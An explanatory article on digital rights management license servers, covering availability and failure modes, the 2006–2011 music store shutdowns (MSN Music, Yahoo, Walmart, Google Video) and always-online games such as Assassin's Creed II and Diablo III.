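# When the Authentication Server Goes Away: DRM Shutdowns, Always-Online Games and Licensed AI Chips

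## How a product comes to depend on a server

Digital rights management (DRM) means technical measures that let a seller control how a buyer uses a digital product after the sale. A rented film may stop working after two days, or a game may refuse to start until its publisher has confirmed the purchase. Many of these measures require a server run by the seller to approve a use or a new device over the internet. The buyer's copy then depends on a machine that the seller pays for and can switch off. Online music stores began switching off their servers in the second half of the 2000s, and game publishers did the same in the following decade. By 2026, switched-off games were the subject of a political dispute in Europe. Since 2023, researchers have also proposed building the same dependence into AI chips so that an authority could stop chips it no longer approves of.

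Research on DRM mostly concerns security, meaning whether people who have not paid can get in. A shutdown raises a problem of availability, which is the share of time in which a legitimate user can use the product. If the server does not respond, for whatever reason, and a legitimate user is locked out as a result, that is an availability failure.

### One protected file, step by step

Windows Media DRM, a Microsoft system that has since been superseded, is a good first example because it has few parts. Microsoft's *Overview of Windows Media DRM* divides the process into packaging, licensing and reading. In packaging, the seller encrypts the song, scrambling it so that it can be played only with the right key, a short piece of secret data. The seller also adds a header to the file with an identifier for the key and the web address where a player can request it. Anyone can then copy the file,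 but no one can play it without the key.

The key arrives in a license, a small signed message that sets out what a device may play, open or compute. The seller's license server checks who may have a license and issues it. According to Microsoft's *Understanding How Windows Media Rights Manager Works*, a license works only on the computer or device that received it, and it can limit the number of plays, forbid copying to a portable player or expire. Because the license is separate from the file, the seller can change the terms without changing the file. In Microsoft's example, a promotional track comes with a license for ten plays, and the seller replaces that license with an unlimited one when the listener pays. Microsoft's *Licensing Packaged Files* also allows a separate clearing house to issue licenses instead of the shop, in which case the clearing house has to stay in business too.

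When the listener presses play, the player first looks for a valid license on the computer's disk. If it finds one, it plays the song without sending anything over the network. It contacts the server at the address in the header only if the license is missing or does not permit the requested action. The more often a device needs a license it does not have, the more it depends on the server.

Streaming services use the same design with more parts. *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems* (Rafi, Shepherd and Markantonakis, 2023) traces the steps for PlayReady, Microsoft's newer system. The player fetches the encrypted film from a content server, reads the key's identifier in the header, obtains a token from an authentication server and then sends a request to the license server. All three servers have to respond before the film starts. In Google's Widevine, the license server authenticates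 the player before sending an encrypted reply, and only a protected module on the device can extract the key from it and decrypt the film. Apple's FairPlay adds a device identifier to the request so the server can limit how many devices on one account play at once.

The seller largely decides whether the device keeps its license afterwards. W3C's *Encrypted Media Extensions* (2026), the current draft of the web standard browsers use to work with such systems, defines two kinds of session. The license disappears when a temporary session closes, but a persistent session leaves it on the device for later use, including offline. Browsers are required to support only the temporary kind, so a film watched in a browser will usually need the license server at every viewing.

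### Signatures, certificates and expiry dates

A device tells a real license from a forged one by checking its digital signature. The signer has two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer computes the signature from the license and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature matches the license, and changing even one character of the license breaks the match. If the manufacturer builds the public key into the device, the device can verify licenses offline.

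A valid signature does not show that an approval is recent, so somebody could record a genuine reply and present it again a year later. To prevent this, a device can include a nonce, a number used once, in its request and accept only a reply tied to that number. Rafi and colleagues note that FairPlay's requests carry a value for this purpose.

A certificate identifies the owner of a public key. It is a signed statement that the key belongs to a named party, and it is usually valid until a set date. The party whose signature the device requires is called the certifying authority. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a blog post by a developer of Google's Chrome browser, explains that website certificates at that time typically lasted several years, and that a certificate still appeared valid if a thief copied the private key in the meantime. The issuer can revoke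 a certificate, which withdraws the approval before it expires, but this works only if a message reaches the device. Expiry needs no message, because the device compares the date in the certificate with its own clock and rejects the certificate once the date has passed. This is hard for a cheat to prevent, and equally hard for an honest owner to get around if the issuer forgets to renew.

### When the check takes place

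The mildest form of dependence is activation, a check made once per installation or machine, after which the product runs without the server. *PlayStation DRM Now Requires One-Time Online Check, as Sony Clarifies Situation* (Co, 2026) reported an example on April 30, 2026. Players had noticed a 30-day countdown on newly bought PlayStation games and feared a monthly check, but Sony said that each game needs only one online check to confirm its license. If an activation server fails, only people who are still installing the product are affected, and they have to wait.

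Other sellers repeat the check on each new device. Songs from Microsoft's MSN Music store played on up to five computers, and Abelson pointed out in *MSN Music RIP* (2008) that an upgraded operating system counted as a new computer. If the server fails, the songs still play on the old computers, but customers can't play them on the replacements they all eventually need.

A product that checks its license periodically keeps working for a limited time after its last successful check. This grace period varies widely between companies. Adobe's *Internet connectivity, offline grace period, and reminders* states that programs such as Photoshop try to validate their license every 30 days. If they cannot, customers on an annual plan get 99 more days offline, with reminders that become daily toward the end, and customers who pay by the month get 30. Microsoft allows more time for organizations with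 many Windows computers. According to its *Key Management Services (KMS) activation planning*, an activation lasts 180 days and the computer tries to renew it every seven. A computer that has been renewing on schedule therefore has at least 173 days left when the server fails, and can try about two dozen more times before its activation expires. The server is also on the customer's own network, and Microsoft recommends a second one for anyone with more than 50 computers. The limit can also be set by usage instead of time. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a scheme in which an AI chip halts once it has done the amount of computation that its signed license allows.

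The most dependent products check with the server all the time. An always-online game, such as the city-building game SimCity in 2013, requires a continuous connection to the publisher's server even for solo play. Streaming systems come close to this by using short licenses that need frequent renewal. *Your DRM Can Watch You Too* (Patat, Sabt and Fouque, 2023) describes renewal in the browser as a repeat of the first exchange. The module on the device generates a request, the browser forwards it, and the server's reply refreshes the license. In one FairPlay mode, playback stops if the device's lease expires without renewal. A server failure therefore interrupts people while they are using the product, unless the seller has allowed a grace period. The Widevine settings in Microsoft's *Media Services v3 with Widevine license template overview* let the seller choose how many seconds a film may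 continue while renewal fails because of a license server problem, with zero meaning no limit.

### Failing closed and failing open

Each of these designs needs a rule for when the server doesn't answer. A device fails closed if it won't work without completing the check, and fails open if it works anyway.

When a web browser can't reach the server it uses to check whether a certificate has been revoked, it can fail open and accept the certificate, or fail closed and reject it. In 2014, according to ImperialViolet, all browsers failed open. They did so because connections drop for no particular reason, and because a hotel network may block everything, including the revocation server, until the guest has logged in on a page that itself needs a certificate. Failing closed would also have let anyone who knocked out one revocation server take down a large number of websites.

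Failing open also lets attackers through, because someone who can intercept a victim's traffic to a bank can usually block the revocation check as well. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares such a check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", since it works 99% of the time but fails in the 1% when it is needed. Chrome's developers decided to drop the online check and instead send browsers a short list of revoked certificates with their updates. An attacker can block the list too, but has to keep blocking it from the moment of revocation, which is much harder than blocking one check during one attack.

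The argument for failing closed is even stronger with DRM. Rafi and colleagues observe that the usual DRM threat model counts legitimate users as potential adversaries, since they fully control the hardware that receives the film. Such a user doesn't have to intercept anything and can simply unplug the network cable, which looks the same from inside the device as a dead server. If the device kept working when it got no reply, anyone could bypass the check by disconnecting it.

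This reasoning assumes that the attacker controls the connection, which is not always true. ImperialViolet gives the example of a signed program that arrives by email. The sender of a malicious program can reach the victim's inbox but usually not the victim's network, so a revocation check that fails open still makes the attack harder. A DRM scheme can seldom count on an attacker who lacks control of the network.

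A device with a grace period fails open for a while and then fails closed. An honest user keeps access through any outage shorter than the grace period, but a cheat also gets access for that long. Sony's countdown can be read as a grace period of this kind. TechRadar's *Sony clarifies ongoing PlayStation DRM issue* reports a suspicion that the check targets people who buy a game, claim a refund and then disconnect the console to keep playing. With a 30-day limit and one mandatory check, that trick would give them at most a month of play.

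### Four ways for the check to fail

Outages are usually short. A server crashes or a network link breaks, engineers repair it, and almost no one notices because the product keeps working through a grace period of a few days.

An overloaded server produces the same error message for the user, but it is still running and cannot keep up with requests. This tends to happen when demand for the product is highest, especially on launch day. Grace periods give little protection then, because most of the people waiting have just bought the product, and a device that has never completed a check has no earlier approval to extend.

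A server closes permanently when its owner goes out of business or decides that running it is no longer worth the money. A grace period only delays the effect. What the buyer keeps depends on whether the product ever needs to check with the server again.

The fourth case, a configuration or expiry error, can occur while every server is running. The server responds promptly but gives the wrong answer, or a certificate in the chain has expired. For example, according to a glossary Microsoft published for Windows Media, every license server holds a list of damaged or corrupted player components. A mistaken entry on such a list would shut out good players. Failing open and grace periods don't necessarily protect the user here, because they apply when a server doesn't respond, not when it explicitly refuses. An expired certificate inside the device is worse in one respect, because it can disable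 every unit in the world at the same minute, including those that have never been online.

Protection can add delay or processing work even when nothing has failed. ImperialViolet reported that a successful revocation check in 2012 took a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second, all of it added to the time a page took to load. Anti-tamper software such as Denuvo, which is added to a game to make its code hard to analyze or alter, also uses processor time while the game runs.

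### How much downtime to expect

Engineers compute availability from two averages, the time a service runs between failures and the time it takes to repair. *The Calculus of Service Availability*, an article on Google's practice, gives the formula as

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR),

where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to repair. A year has 8,760 hours, so a license server that is up 99.9% of the time is down for 0.1% of that, or 8.8 hours.

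If a product needs several services to be running at once, its availability is their availabilities multiplied together. AWS's *Availability with dependencies* calls such services hard dependencies, as opposed to soft dependencies, which users can tolerate losing for a time. If each of the three servers behind a PlayReady film is up 99.9% of the time, all three are up together about 99.7% of the time (0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999), which leaves about 26 hours of downtime a year.

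| Each service is up | One service: downtime per year | Three services that must all answer |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88 hours | 260 hours |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 26 hours |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 2.6 hours |

The last column assumes that the services fail independently. They seldom do, since they may share a data center or a network link, but for a chain of this kind the assumption errs on the safe side. Overlapping outages add up to less than 26 hours, and outages that never overlap add up to barely more. For backups, the same assumption overstates availability. *The Calculus of Service Availability* calculates that three copies of a 99.9% service, any one of which is enough, should in theory reach nine nines (99.9999999%), but adds that real copies fall far short of this because some failures hit them all together. AWS cautions that published availability figures are targets that services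 often beat, so multiplying them gives only a rough order of magnitude. Google's rule of thumb is that each critical dependency should have one more nine than the product that relies on it.

How much of the 8.8 hours of downtime affects a customer depends on when the product checks with the server. A player of an always-online game is exposed to all of it. Someone who activates a program once, at a random moment, has a one in a thousand chance of finding the server down and can try again later. An office computer under Microsoft's 180-day scheme would be unaffected unless the outage lasted most of that period.

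Permanent closure outweighs all of these figures. Repair time becomes infinite, and availability falls to zero for every use that needs a new check. Suppose an always-online game's server is up 99.9% of the time for five years, and then the publisher closes it. Ordinary outages make the game unavailable for about 44 hours in those five years. Over the twenty years in which the player might want to play it, the game is available just under 25% of the time.

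## Music stores turn off their license servers, 2006 to 2011

In April 2008 Microsoft told people who had bought songs from MSN Music, its former online store, that it would soon stop issuing licenses for them. The company backed down within two months. Yahoo and Walmart sent their customers similar notices the same year. In 2007 Major League Baseball had already cut off people who had bought recordings of its games, and Google had announced it would do the same to buyers of its videos.

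### MSN Music and PlaysForSure

Microsoft opened a preview of the store in the United States on September 1, 2004. Microsoft (2004) announced songs from all the major record labels at 99 cents each, under what it called "consistent, generous rules for use". A buyer could play a song on five computers, copy it to portable players without limit and burn a playlist to CD up to seven times. The songs used PlaysForSure, a Microsoft DRM scheme built on the Windows Media system. *Exemptions to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (Soghoian, 2008) lists Napster, Rhapsody, Yahoo Music and Walmart among the other stores that adopted it.

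According to Directions on Microsoft's *MSN Stops Selling Music* (2006), Microsoft ran MSN Music to guarantee a large library of songs in its own format while Apple's iPod and iTunes dominated the market. The strategy failed, and Thomas's *MSN Music* (2006) put the store's share of the download market in May 2006 at 3%, against roughly 80% for Apple. Microsoft stopped selling songs there that November and copied Apple's approach by offering its own player, software and store under the name Zune. Songs from MSN Music would not play on a Zune.

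For the next 18 months, Microsoft kept the license servers running for its former customers. On April 22, 2008, Rob Bennett, MSN's entertainment manager, emailed them to say that the company would stop issuing keys and authorizing computers on August 31.

### What would have stopped, and when

Streaming Media's *When DRM Key Servers Vanish, Where Do Users Turn?* quotes Bennett telling customers that their keys did not expire. This was accurate, since a computer that already held a song's license could keep playing the song without the server.

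After the cutoff, customers would be unable to get new keys. They would need one for every song if they moved their collection to a new computer or upgraded an old one from Windows XP to Windows Vista. Customers who reinstalled Windows after a virus or replaced a failed disk would also need new keys, even if they had kept copies of the files. Nor could customers change their list of five authorized computers, because changes went through the server. Until the cutoff, Abelson explained, a customer who bought a sixth computer could remove one of the five and authorize the new one.

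Cheng (2008), in *DRM sucks redux*, observed that in practice the authorizations would "expire when the computer does". Customers would therefore have lost their songs over several years, as their computers wore out. Soghoian cites a 2007 Carnegie Mellon University study that found disk replacement rates of 2% to 4% a year, and up to 13% for some systems. At 3% a year, about 14% of customers with a single authorized computer would have lost their songs to disk failure within five years, and at 13% a year, about half would have.

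Replacing whole computers would have cut customers off from their music faster. If people keep a computer for five years, and the machines in use are of all ages, few of these customers would have noticed anything on September 1, but about a fifth would have lost their music in the first year and nearly all by the end of the fifth.

Extra authorized computers would have given some protection. If two computers each have a 14% chance of disk failure over five years, and the failures are independent, the chance that both disks fail is about 2%. Bennett advised customers to authorize any additional computers before the deadline, but that helped only people who already owned them.

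### Microsoft's reasons and the reaction

Bennett explained the decision the next day to the technology news site CNET (Sandoval, 2008, *Microsoft's Rob Bennett defends DRM decision*). He said that every new version of the operating system made DRM more complicated. Microsoft had to write new code and configurations each time, and customers phoned because they could not download licenses. He also said that only a "small number" of people were affected and that the company preferred to concentrate on Zune.

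This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that the cost of a license server includes more than electricity and hardware, which may be cheap. The server has to work with constantly changing software on customers' computers, so someone has to maintain the whole system for as long as customers need keys, including long after the last sale.

Bennett also blamed the record labels, saying that Microsoft would have sold unprotected songs from the start if the labels had let it. Los Angeles Times' *MSN* (2008) supports part of this, reporting that every major-label track in the online stores of that period came with copying limits. The labels' demands explain those limits, but not why Microsoft chose to stop issuing keys.

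A week after the email the digital rights group EFF (2008), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sent an open letter to Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer. It disputed Bennett's remark that "no one ever foresaw being in this situation", since the problem was easy to foresee once the store had closed in 2006. The letter made five demands:

1. a public apology;
2. a refund for each song or, if the customer preferred, an unprotected replacement from another store;
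3. permanent access to receipts or, better, payment of legal costs for any customer accused of infringement over an MSN song;
4. an end to DRM in the Zune store and, until then, a promise to compensate Zune customers if the same thing happened to them;
5. advertisements in music magazines and big-city newspapers so that customers would know their options.

The Los Angeles Times piece sided with Microsoft on refunds, comparing them to reimbursing people whose copy of Office for an old version of Windows no longer ran on a new one. It also pointed out that several earlier music sellers had failed in the same way and that vinyl records warp and scratch. EFF replied to the vinyl comparison in its own commentary, saying that decades-old records still play on any brand of turntable.

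The disagreement is about whether a downloaded song is more like a record or a program. Microsoft's advertising matters because the store sold downloads at full price with no end date, so buyers had little reason to think of them as software with a limited life. The Los Angeles Times piece conceded that DRM would remain suspect as long as sellers put it on goods marketed as permanent copies. It also proposed a database of past purchases that would let customers download their songs again in other formats.

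Microsoft reversed its decision on June 18. In a letter to customers, reproduced in its *MSN Music continues to support authorization new license keys* (2008), the company promised new keys and authorizations "through at least the end of 2011". It would then look at how many people still used the service and decide what to do. Some reports treated the end of 2011 as a new closing date, although it was only a minimum. The servers were still running in 2010, but it is unclear when Microsoft turned them off.

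Some accounts make the doubtful claim that Microsoft, when it closed the store in 2006, promised to keep the servers running for five years. That promise would have lasted until November 2011, almost exactly when the extension ended. But EFF's letter does not mention it, even though a broken promise would have been EFF's best argument, so the claim needs a statement from 2006 to support it.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, also had a file on MSN Music. The FTC's *Staff Closing Letters* lists a letter dated September 30, 2008, that closed the matter, but includes no reason. Microsoft had already extended the service by then.

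### Burning the songs to CD

Microsoft officially advised customers to burn the songs to audio CDs. This worked because an ordinary audio CD has no license check. Windows Media Player decrypted each song, converted it to CD audio and wrote it to the disc. The customer could then copy the songs from the disc to any computer as unprotected files.

Burning songs to CD and copying them back need not have hurt the sound much. MSN Music sold compressed files at an average of 160 kilobits per second, so some detail was already gone. Burning a CD preserves what is left, but turning the CD into MP3 files compresses the music a second time and removes a little more. Cheng called the result "lossy" and "lousy", but in Bennett's experience the difference was small. The Los Angeles Times piece pointed out that customers could avoid any further loss by copying the CD back in a lossless format, though the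 new files would be several times larger than the originals.

Labor was a bigger objection. A CD holds about 80 minutes, or some 20 four-minute songs, so a customer with 500 songs would have had to burn 25 discs and copy them all back. EFF stressed that this burden fell most heavily on Microsoft's best customers. It also saw a legal risk, because customers might have no proof of purchase and some copyright owners might not accept that the copies were lawful. The legal objection seems weaker, since the store's own terms allowed burning. Christopher Levy, who ran the DRM company BuyDRM, told Streaming Media that every major music service offered burning where the label agreed, though it was less clear what a customer could do with the disc afterwards.

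The method also depended on timing, because a customer could burn a song only on a computer that could still play it. Soghoian argued that this made the method useless once the servers were off. That goes too far for PlaysForSure, since an authorized computer already had its license and should have been able to keep burning songs. But a customer whose only computer failed after the cutoff could no longer make the discs. The method helped customers who read the email and burned their songs before the servers were turned off.

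For other products there was no such exit. Soghoian notes that burning an audio CD does nothing for protected films or software.

### Yahoo, Walmart, baseball and Google

Yahoo's music store, opened in 2005, used PlaysForSure, so its customers faced the same gradual loss. In late July 2008, Yahoo announced it would stop issuing keys after September 30. The Los Angeles Times' *Yahoo pulls an MSN Music (only faster)* called this unusually quick for a company that was not going out of business. Sony had closed its Connect store in March but was supporting the songs until the end of the year.

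Yahoo kept to its shutdown date but offered compensation within about a week. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Yahoo rethinks* (2008), customers could get coupons for replacement MP3 files at Rhapsody, which had taken over Yahoo's subscription service, and possibly a refund. MP3 files have no DRM, so the replacements would have kept working without a license server.

The terms were less generous than they looked. All About Jazz's *Yahoo Music refunds can be Rhapsody credit* quotes a statement in which Yahoo offered coupons to customers who had problems with their licenses after the store closed, and refunds to those with "serious problems" with that arrangement. The offer ended on December 31, 2008, three months after the cutoff, when most customers' computers would still have been working. Someone whose disk failed in 2010 would have discovered the loss more than a year too late to claim.

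Walmart gave its customers even less time, 13 days. It had begun selling unprotected MP3s in August 2007 and stopped selling protected songs in February 2008. On September 26, 2008, it told buyers of the protected songs that it would shut down its DRM system on October 9. The notice, quoted in part on the home-audio site Audioholics, warned that people who had not burned their songs to CD would be unable to recover them after a system crash. EFF was surprised that Walmart had learned nothing from the other two stores and had offered no compensation.

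At 11:03 p.m. on October 9, the day of the cutoff, Walmart sent an email saying it would keep its license servers running. Gizmodo's *Walmart Changes Mind on DRM, Keeps Servers Running* (2008) reprinted the email. Walmart promised to keep the servers on only "for the present time", and it still recommended CDs. Unlike Microsoft, it gave customers no date to plan around. Consumerist's *Walmart Decides To Honor DRM-Protected MP3 Purchases After All* (2008) warned that the company could still turn the servers off a few weeks later.

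Buyers of baseball games and Google videos had faced a more abrupt loss the year before, because their files needed approval at every viewing. Major League Baseball sold recordings of complete games, and fans had to log in through a page on its website to confirm that they were using a licensed computer. Madisonian's *Bad Experiences with MLB's DRM* describes how the league changed its DRM scheme and removed the page. The recordings stopped working on every computer, and fans found out only when they tried to watch them. The league was still selling downloads, but it had not moved its old customers to the new system.

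Streaming Media later quoted a promise on the league's website to make the recordings available again at no extra cost. Levy blamed such failures on careless operators rather than on DRM itself. Levy was selling DRM, but the baseball case fits this explanation fairly well, since the league could have kept the old login page until it had replaced the files. The argument works less well for a store that has closed, because even a careful operator will eventually want to stop paying for the license server.

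Google opened a video store in early 2006 and closed it about a year and a half later. Its player checked each purchased video with a server every time someone watched it. The email quoted in Fortune's *Critics slam Google's video reversal* (2007) gave customers less than ten days' notice, until August 15, 2007. Google first offered customers credit that they could spend only on purchases through its payment service, Google Checkout. After complaints, it apologized and announced full refunds to customers' credit cards (Reddy, 2007, *An update on Google Video feedback*). Customers could also keep the credit and watch their videos for another six months. Microsoft also gave full refunds when it closed its ebook store in 2019.

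| Store | Notice | What stopped, or would have stopped | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Video, 2007 | Less than ten days | All viewing | Card refunds, extra credit and six more months of viewing |
| Major League Baseball, 2007 | None reported | All viewing | Promise to restore the recordings free of charge |
| MSN Music, 2008 | 131 days | Playing songs on a new computer, a new operating system or a replaced disk | Servers kept until at least the end of 2011 |
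| Yahoo Music, 2008 | About two months | The same | MP3 coupons or refunds, offered until December 31, 2008 |
| Walmart, 2008 | 13 days | The same | Servers kept "for the present time" |

Keeping the servers on preserved access to the songs but left customers dependent on the same company. A refund ended that dependence, but the buyer lost the film or had to find it elsewhere. DRM-free replacements were best for the customer, but only Yahoo offered them, briefly and through another store.

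All five companies were also large. Soghoian argued that Google, Yahoo and Microsoft could afford to close their stores gently, and that a small company in trouble probably could not pay refunds or run servers for years. The retailer Circuit City had the money to do both when it closed DIVX, a disc rental system it had launched in 1998, whose players dialed a billing server over the telephone. It announced the end of DIVX in June 1999, refunded customers who had bought unlimited access to a disc and kept the server running for two more years. Every disc stopped working on June 30, 2001.

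### A request for permission to break the locks

Customers who lost access could in principle have removed the DRM themselves. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids this, even for someone who has paid for the song, unless the government grants an exemption, and it considers requests every three years. In December 2008 Soghoian, then a student fellow at Harvard's Berkman Center, requested an exemption that would apply once a store's authentication servers had stopped working.

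The petition relied on an existing exemption for dongles, small devices that some expensive programs require in a computer's printer or USB port before they will run. If a dongle broke and the owner could not get a replacement, the owner could lawfully bypass the check. Soghoian argued that a license server was the modern version of a dongle and that the same exemption should apply when a server was shut down.

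In July 2010 the U.S. Copyright Office recommended against the request but supported the dongle exemption again, because only the dongle request had evidence of harm. Microsoft and Walmart still had their servers on, and Yahoo, Google and Circuit City had compensated their customers, so nobody had shown an actual loss. The Office called the prediction that future closures would leave people without a remedy "pure conjecture". Soghoian had also weakened the request by agreeing at the hearing that a refund was a satisfactory remedy.

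The Office had a reasonable case on the facts before it, but it gave little weight to how slowly these losses develop. It counted Yahoo's customers as fully refunded, although Yahoo's offer had ended in 2008 and their computers would keep failing for years. Microsoft's commitment was due to run out at the end of 2011, about halfway through the three years the decision covered. The companies' concessions had helped customers in the short term, but they had also removed the evidence of harm, so customers lost a legal way to help themselves.

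### How far the shutdowns ended protected downloads

By the time Walmart sent its notice, the music business was already abandoning DRM for songs sold one at a time. In April 2007, four months before Google's notice, the earliest in the table, EMI and Apple announced that iTunes would sell the label's songs without DRM. Napster converted its catalog of six million songs to MP3 in May 2008. Around the time of Yahoo's closure, Audioholics reported that all four major labels had agreed to sell music without DRM. But Soghoian found in December 2008 that most music on iTunes was still protected and that only a third of Zune's selection came as MP3s.

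The shutdowns cannot have started this change, but they may have sped it up. Bennett said in April 2008 that the labels had begun to see that DRM punished paying customers more than people who wanted to get around it, and each shutdown gave newspapers a new example. But this is weak evidence of what persuaded the labels, and Bennett had an obvious interest in shifting attention to them.

At Walmart, by contrast, the move to unprotected MP3s clearly led to the shutdown. Walmart called the shutdown the "final stage" of that move in a notice quoted in BetaNews' *Wal-Mart ceases DRM support for music downloads* (2008). Once a store sold only unprotected songs, its license servers brought in no new revenue and served a shrinking group of past customers. Napster faced the same expense but kept its servers on when it switched to MP3. It did not exchange the protected songs it had already sold, so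 earlier buyers still depended on those servers.

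## Solo games that needed a live server, 2010 to 2014

While music sellers were giving up DRM, several PC game publishers tied their games more closely to a server. MSN Music's customers had needed the license server only when they changed computers, but from 2010 buyers of some solo games needed the publisher's server the whole time they played, so they noticed a fault at once. Server failures locked paying customers out of Assassin's Creed II at its launch in 2010, Diablo III in 2012 and SimCity in 2013, though many of them meant to play alone.

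### From one check to a constant connection

Most PC games with online DRM used activation, but in 2008 the American publisher Electronic Arts (EA) planned a stricter system for its space adventure Mass Effect. The game would activate at first launch and then check again within ten days, in case the copy's serial number had leaked. Rock Paper Shotgun's *User-Generated Discontent* reproduced a developer's post explaining that the game would first try this check with five days left, so players would not have noticed a short outage. Customers still objected, and according to Shacknews' *Electronic Arts Responds to Copy Protection Outcry*, EA dropped the ten-day check that May and promised to leave it out of its next big game, Spore.

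In January 2010, the French publisher Ubisoft went much further with a new system that required a permanent connection in every mode of a game, including solo play. If the connection dropped, the game paused until it came back.

Piracy was the main reason solo games required a live server. GameSpot's *Assassin's Creed II to use new PC DRM platform* reported that the first Assassin's Creed had leaked six weeks before its 2008 PC release, and that a lawsuit over the leak put the number of illegal copies at about 700,000. Activation does little to stop customers from sharing an account with friends, because each copy runs without the server once it has been approved. Ubisoft told the German site Gameswelt, in *Ubisofts Kopierschutz*, that a permanent connection let it verify that nobody else was using the same account, and that the offline mode of Steam, the largest PC game store, gave less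 protection.

Publishers also described the connection as a service. In a Q&A printed in *Ubisoft confirms DRM strategy for PC games* (Williamson, 2010), Ubisoft promised unlimited installations, play without the disc in the drive, and saved games stored online so that a player could continue on another computer. Blizzard, the maker of Diablo III, also had to worry about cheating. It planned an auction house where players would sell each other virtual weapons for real money, and anyone who could forge a weapon on a home computer could have ruined that market. EA wanted neighboring cities in SimCity to trade with and pollute one another.

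Few of these benefits require a solo player to stay connected. A game can keep a save on the player's disk and upload it later. Blizzard could have allowed offline characters and barred them from the auction house. Shared regions need a server only when other people are in them. Of the reasons publishers gave, only piracy explains why they would refuse a solo player whose connection had failed, and they offered the least evidence for it.

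### Ubisoft's first week

The system debuted in early March 2010 with Assassin's Creed II and the submarine simulation Silent Hunter 5. On Sunday, March 7, within days of the European release, many people who tried to start either game got an error. Ubisoft first blamed "exceptional demand" and later a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood servers with requests so that real ones cannot get through.

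Reports differ on how long the Ubisoft server outage lasted. Ubisoft said in a statement quoted by Faylor (2010), in *Ubisoft DRM Issues Leave Games Temporarily Unplayable for Some (Updated)*, that service was limited from 2:30 p.m. to 9 p.m. Paris time, or six and a half hours. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Ubisoft's DRM Servers Broken All Day* put it at more than ten hours. Yam's *Ubisoft Revive DRM Servers After DDoS Attack* accounts for most of the gap by reporting that logins partly worked again at 10 p.m. and fully at 1 a.m.

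Ubisoft also said that the attack did not affect 95% of players. The attack had blocked only new requests, so people already playing could continue. But the figure means little unless we know whom Ubisoft counted as a player. If it counted everyone who owned the games, and one owner in ten tried to start one during the attack, then the 5% affected would be half of those who tried.

The attack also exposed a weakness that more capacity does not remove. Less than six weeks earlier, Ubisoft had promised backup servers and round-the-clock monitoring (Martin, 2010, *Ubisoft's DRM servers go down, games unplayable*). Backup servers help when many customers log in at once, because the number of customers is limited, but an attacker can keep adding traffic. Because the games would not start without the login service, anyone who knocked out one company's service could stop all its customers from starting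 a game. A second attack followed on March 8.

Ubisoft then loosened the system in stages. At first, a player who lost the connection went back to the last checkpoint. The first patch, described in Shacknews' *Assassin's Creed 2 DRM Tweaked in First PC Patch*, let the player resume exactly where the connection dropped. By early 2011, according to GameSpot's *Ubisoft relaxes DRM on select titles*, Assassin's Creed II and the spy game Splinter Cell: Conviction needed the server only when the player started the game, but the strategy game The Settlers 7 still needed it throughout play.

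When Ubisoft carried out a planned server move in February 2012, the effect on players depended largely on the type of check each game used. Game Informer's *Ubisoft server migrations will take some of its games offline* (2012) listed six games that nobody would be able to play on the day of the move, including The Settlers 7. Assassin's Creed Revelations, which needed only activation, would keep working for people who had already activated it. PC Gamer's *Ubisoft DRM server downtime locks players out of Anno 2070* reported that new buyers had to wait. Ubisoft also misjudged which of its games depended on the servers. It had promised that the city-building game Anno 2070 would be unaffected, but many players could not start it.

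In September 2012 Ubisoft announced that it had stopped requiring a permanent internet connection. Stephanie Perotti, its worldwide director for online games, said in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Ubisoft On DRM, Piracy And PC Games* (2012) that games would need one activation and could be activated on as many computers as the buyer liked. She said the policy dated from June 2011. Engadget's *Ubisoft doing away with 'always-on' DRM* (2012) found two games released after that date with the old system, which Ubisoft had removed only after complaints.

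The interview was also the best opportunity to learn whether the system had reduced piracy. In July 2011 Ubisoft had called it a success that brought "a clear reduction in piracy". Thirteen months later its chief executive put PC piracy at more than 90%. Both statements could be true if the system worked only on the games that used it, but Perotti called the first one "an unfortunate comment" and declined to release any data, citing confidentiality. Perotti and a colleague also declined to call the policy a mistake. The public record therefore shows how the system harmed customers but includes no measurement of its effect on piracy. Crackers had reportedly broken the protection on Silent Hunter 5 within days, and Ubisoft replied only that cracked copies were incomplete. Publishers later used anti-tamper software such as Denuvo to try to stop crackers from modifying games in this way.

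In 2010, Ubisoft said that if it ever stopped the service, it would release a patch to make the games playable offline. The system was gone by 2024, but customers had reason to recall the promise that year, when Ubisoft closed The Crew, an online racing game.

### Diablo III and Error 37

Diablo III is an action game in which one to four players fight demons and collect equipment. Blizzard released it on May 15, 2012, and required an internet connection even for solo play. GamesBeat reported more than two million advance orders and over 8,000 midnight events in shops. When the servers opened, players saw the message "Error 37", which meant the login servers were full.

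In an apology reprinted in PC Gamer's *Blizzard apologises for Diablo 3 server issues*, Blizzard conceded that despite "very aggressive projections" its preparations "did not go far enough". It attributed the problems to the number of people logging in at once and a fault in the system that recorded players' achievements. Blizzard said the service was running fairly smoothly by late evening on May 15, but it postponed the auction house to stabilize the service. Europeans waited longer for a dependable connection. In a statement printed in GamesIndustry.biz's *South Korean Diablo 3 players offered refund*, Blizzard said it had added hardware over the following weeks and that European players had had consistent access since June 2.

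South Korea's Fair Trade Commission investigated Blizzard after the company refused refunds to Diablo III players who could not log in. According to PC Gamer's *Blizzard offices raided over Diablo 3 refund policy*, hundreds of players complained, and officials seized documents at the company's Korean office. Park (2012), in *Diablo3 users to get refunds from Blizzardf*, reported that the commission was examining whether the sales contract was unfair and whether Blizzard was liable for poor preparation. Liability for poor preparation would have made server capacity part of what a seller owes its customers. In the same week, Blizzard scheduled two hours of maintenance on the Asian server, but it took more than a day.

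Blizzard then offered full refunds in South Korea to anyone below level 40 who applied between June 25 and July 3. The commission also fined the company eight million won, about $7,000, according to GosuGamers' *Korea fines Blizzard $7,000 for refusing Diablo 3 refunds*, which relied on another site's report. The fine came to less than one cent for each of the country's estimated 900,000 buyers. The refunds must have cost Blizzard far more, and Korean players got them because a regulator had stepped in.

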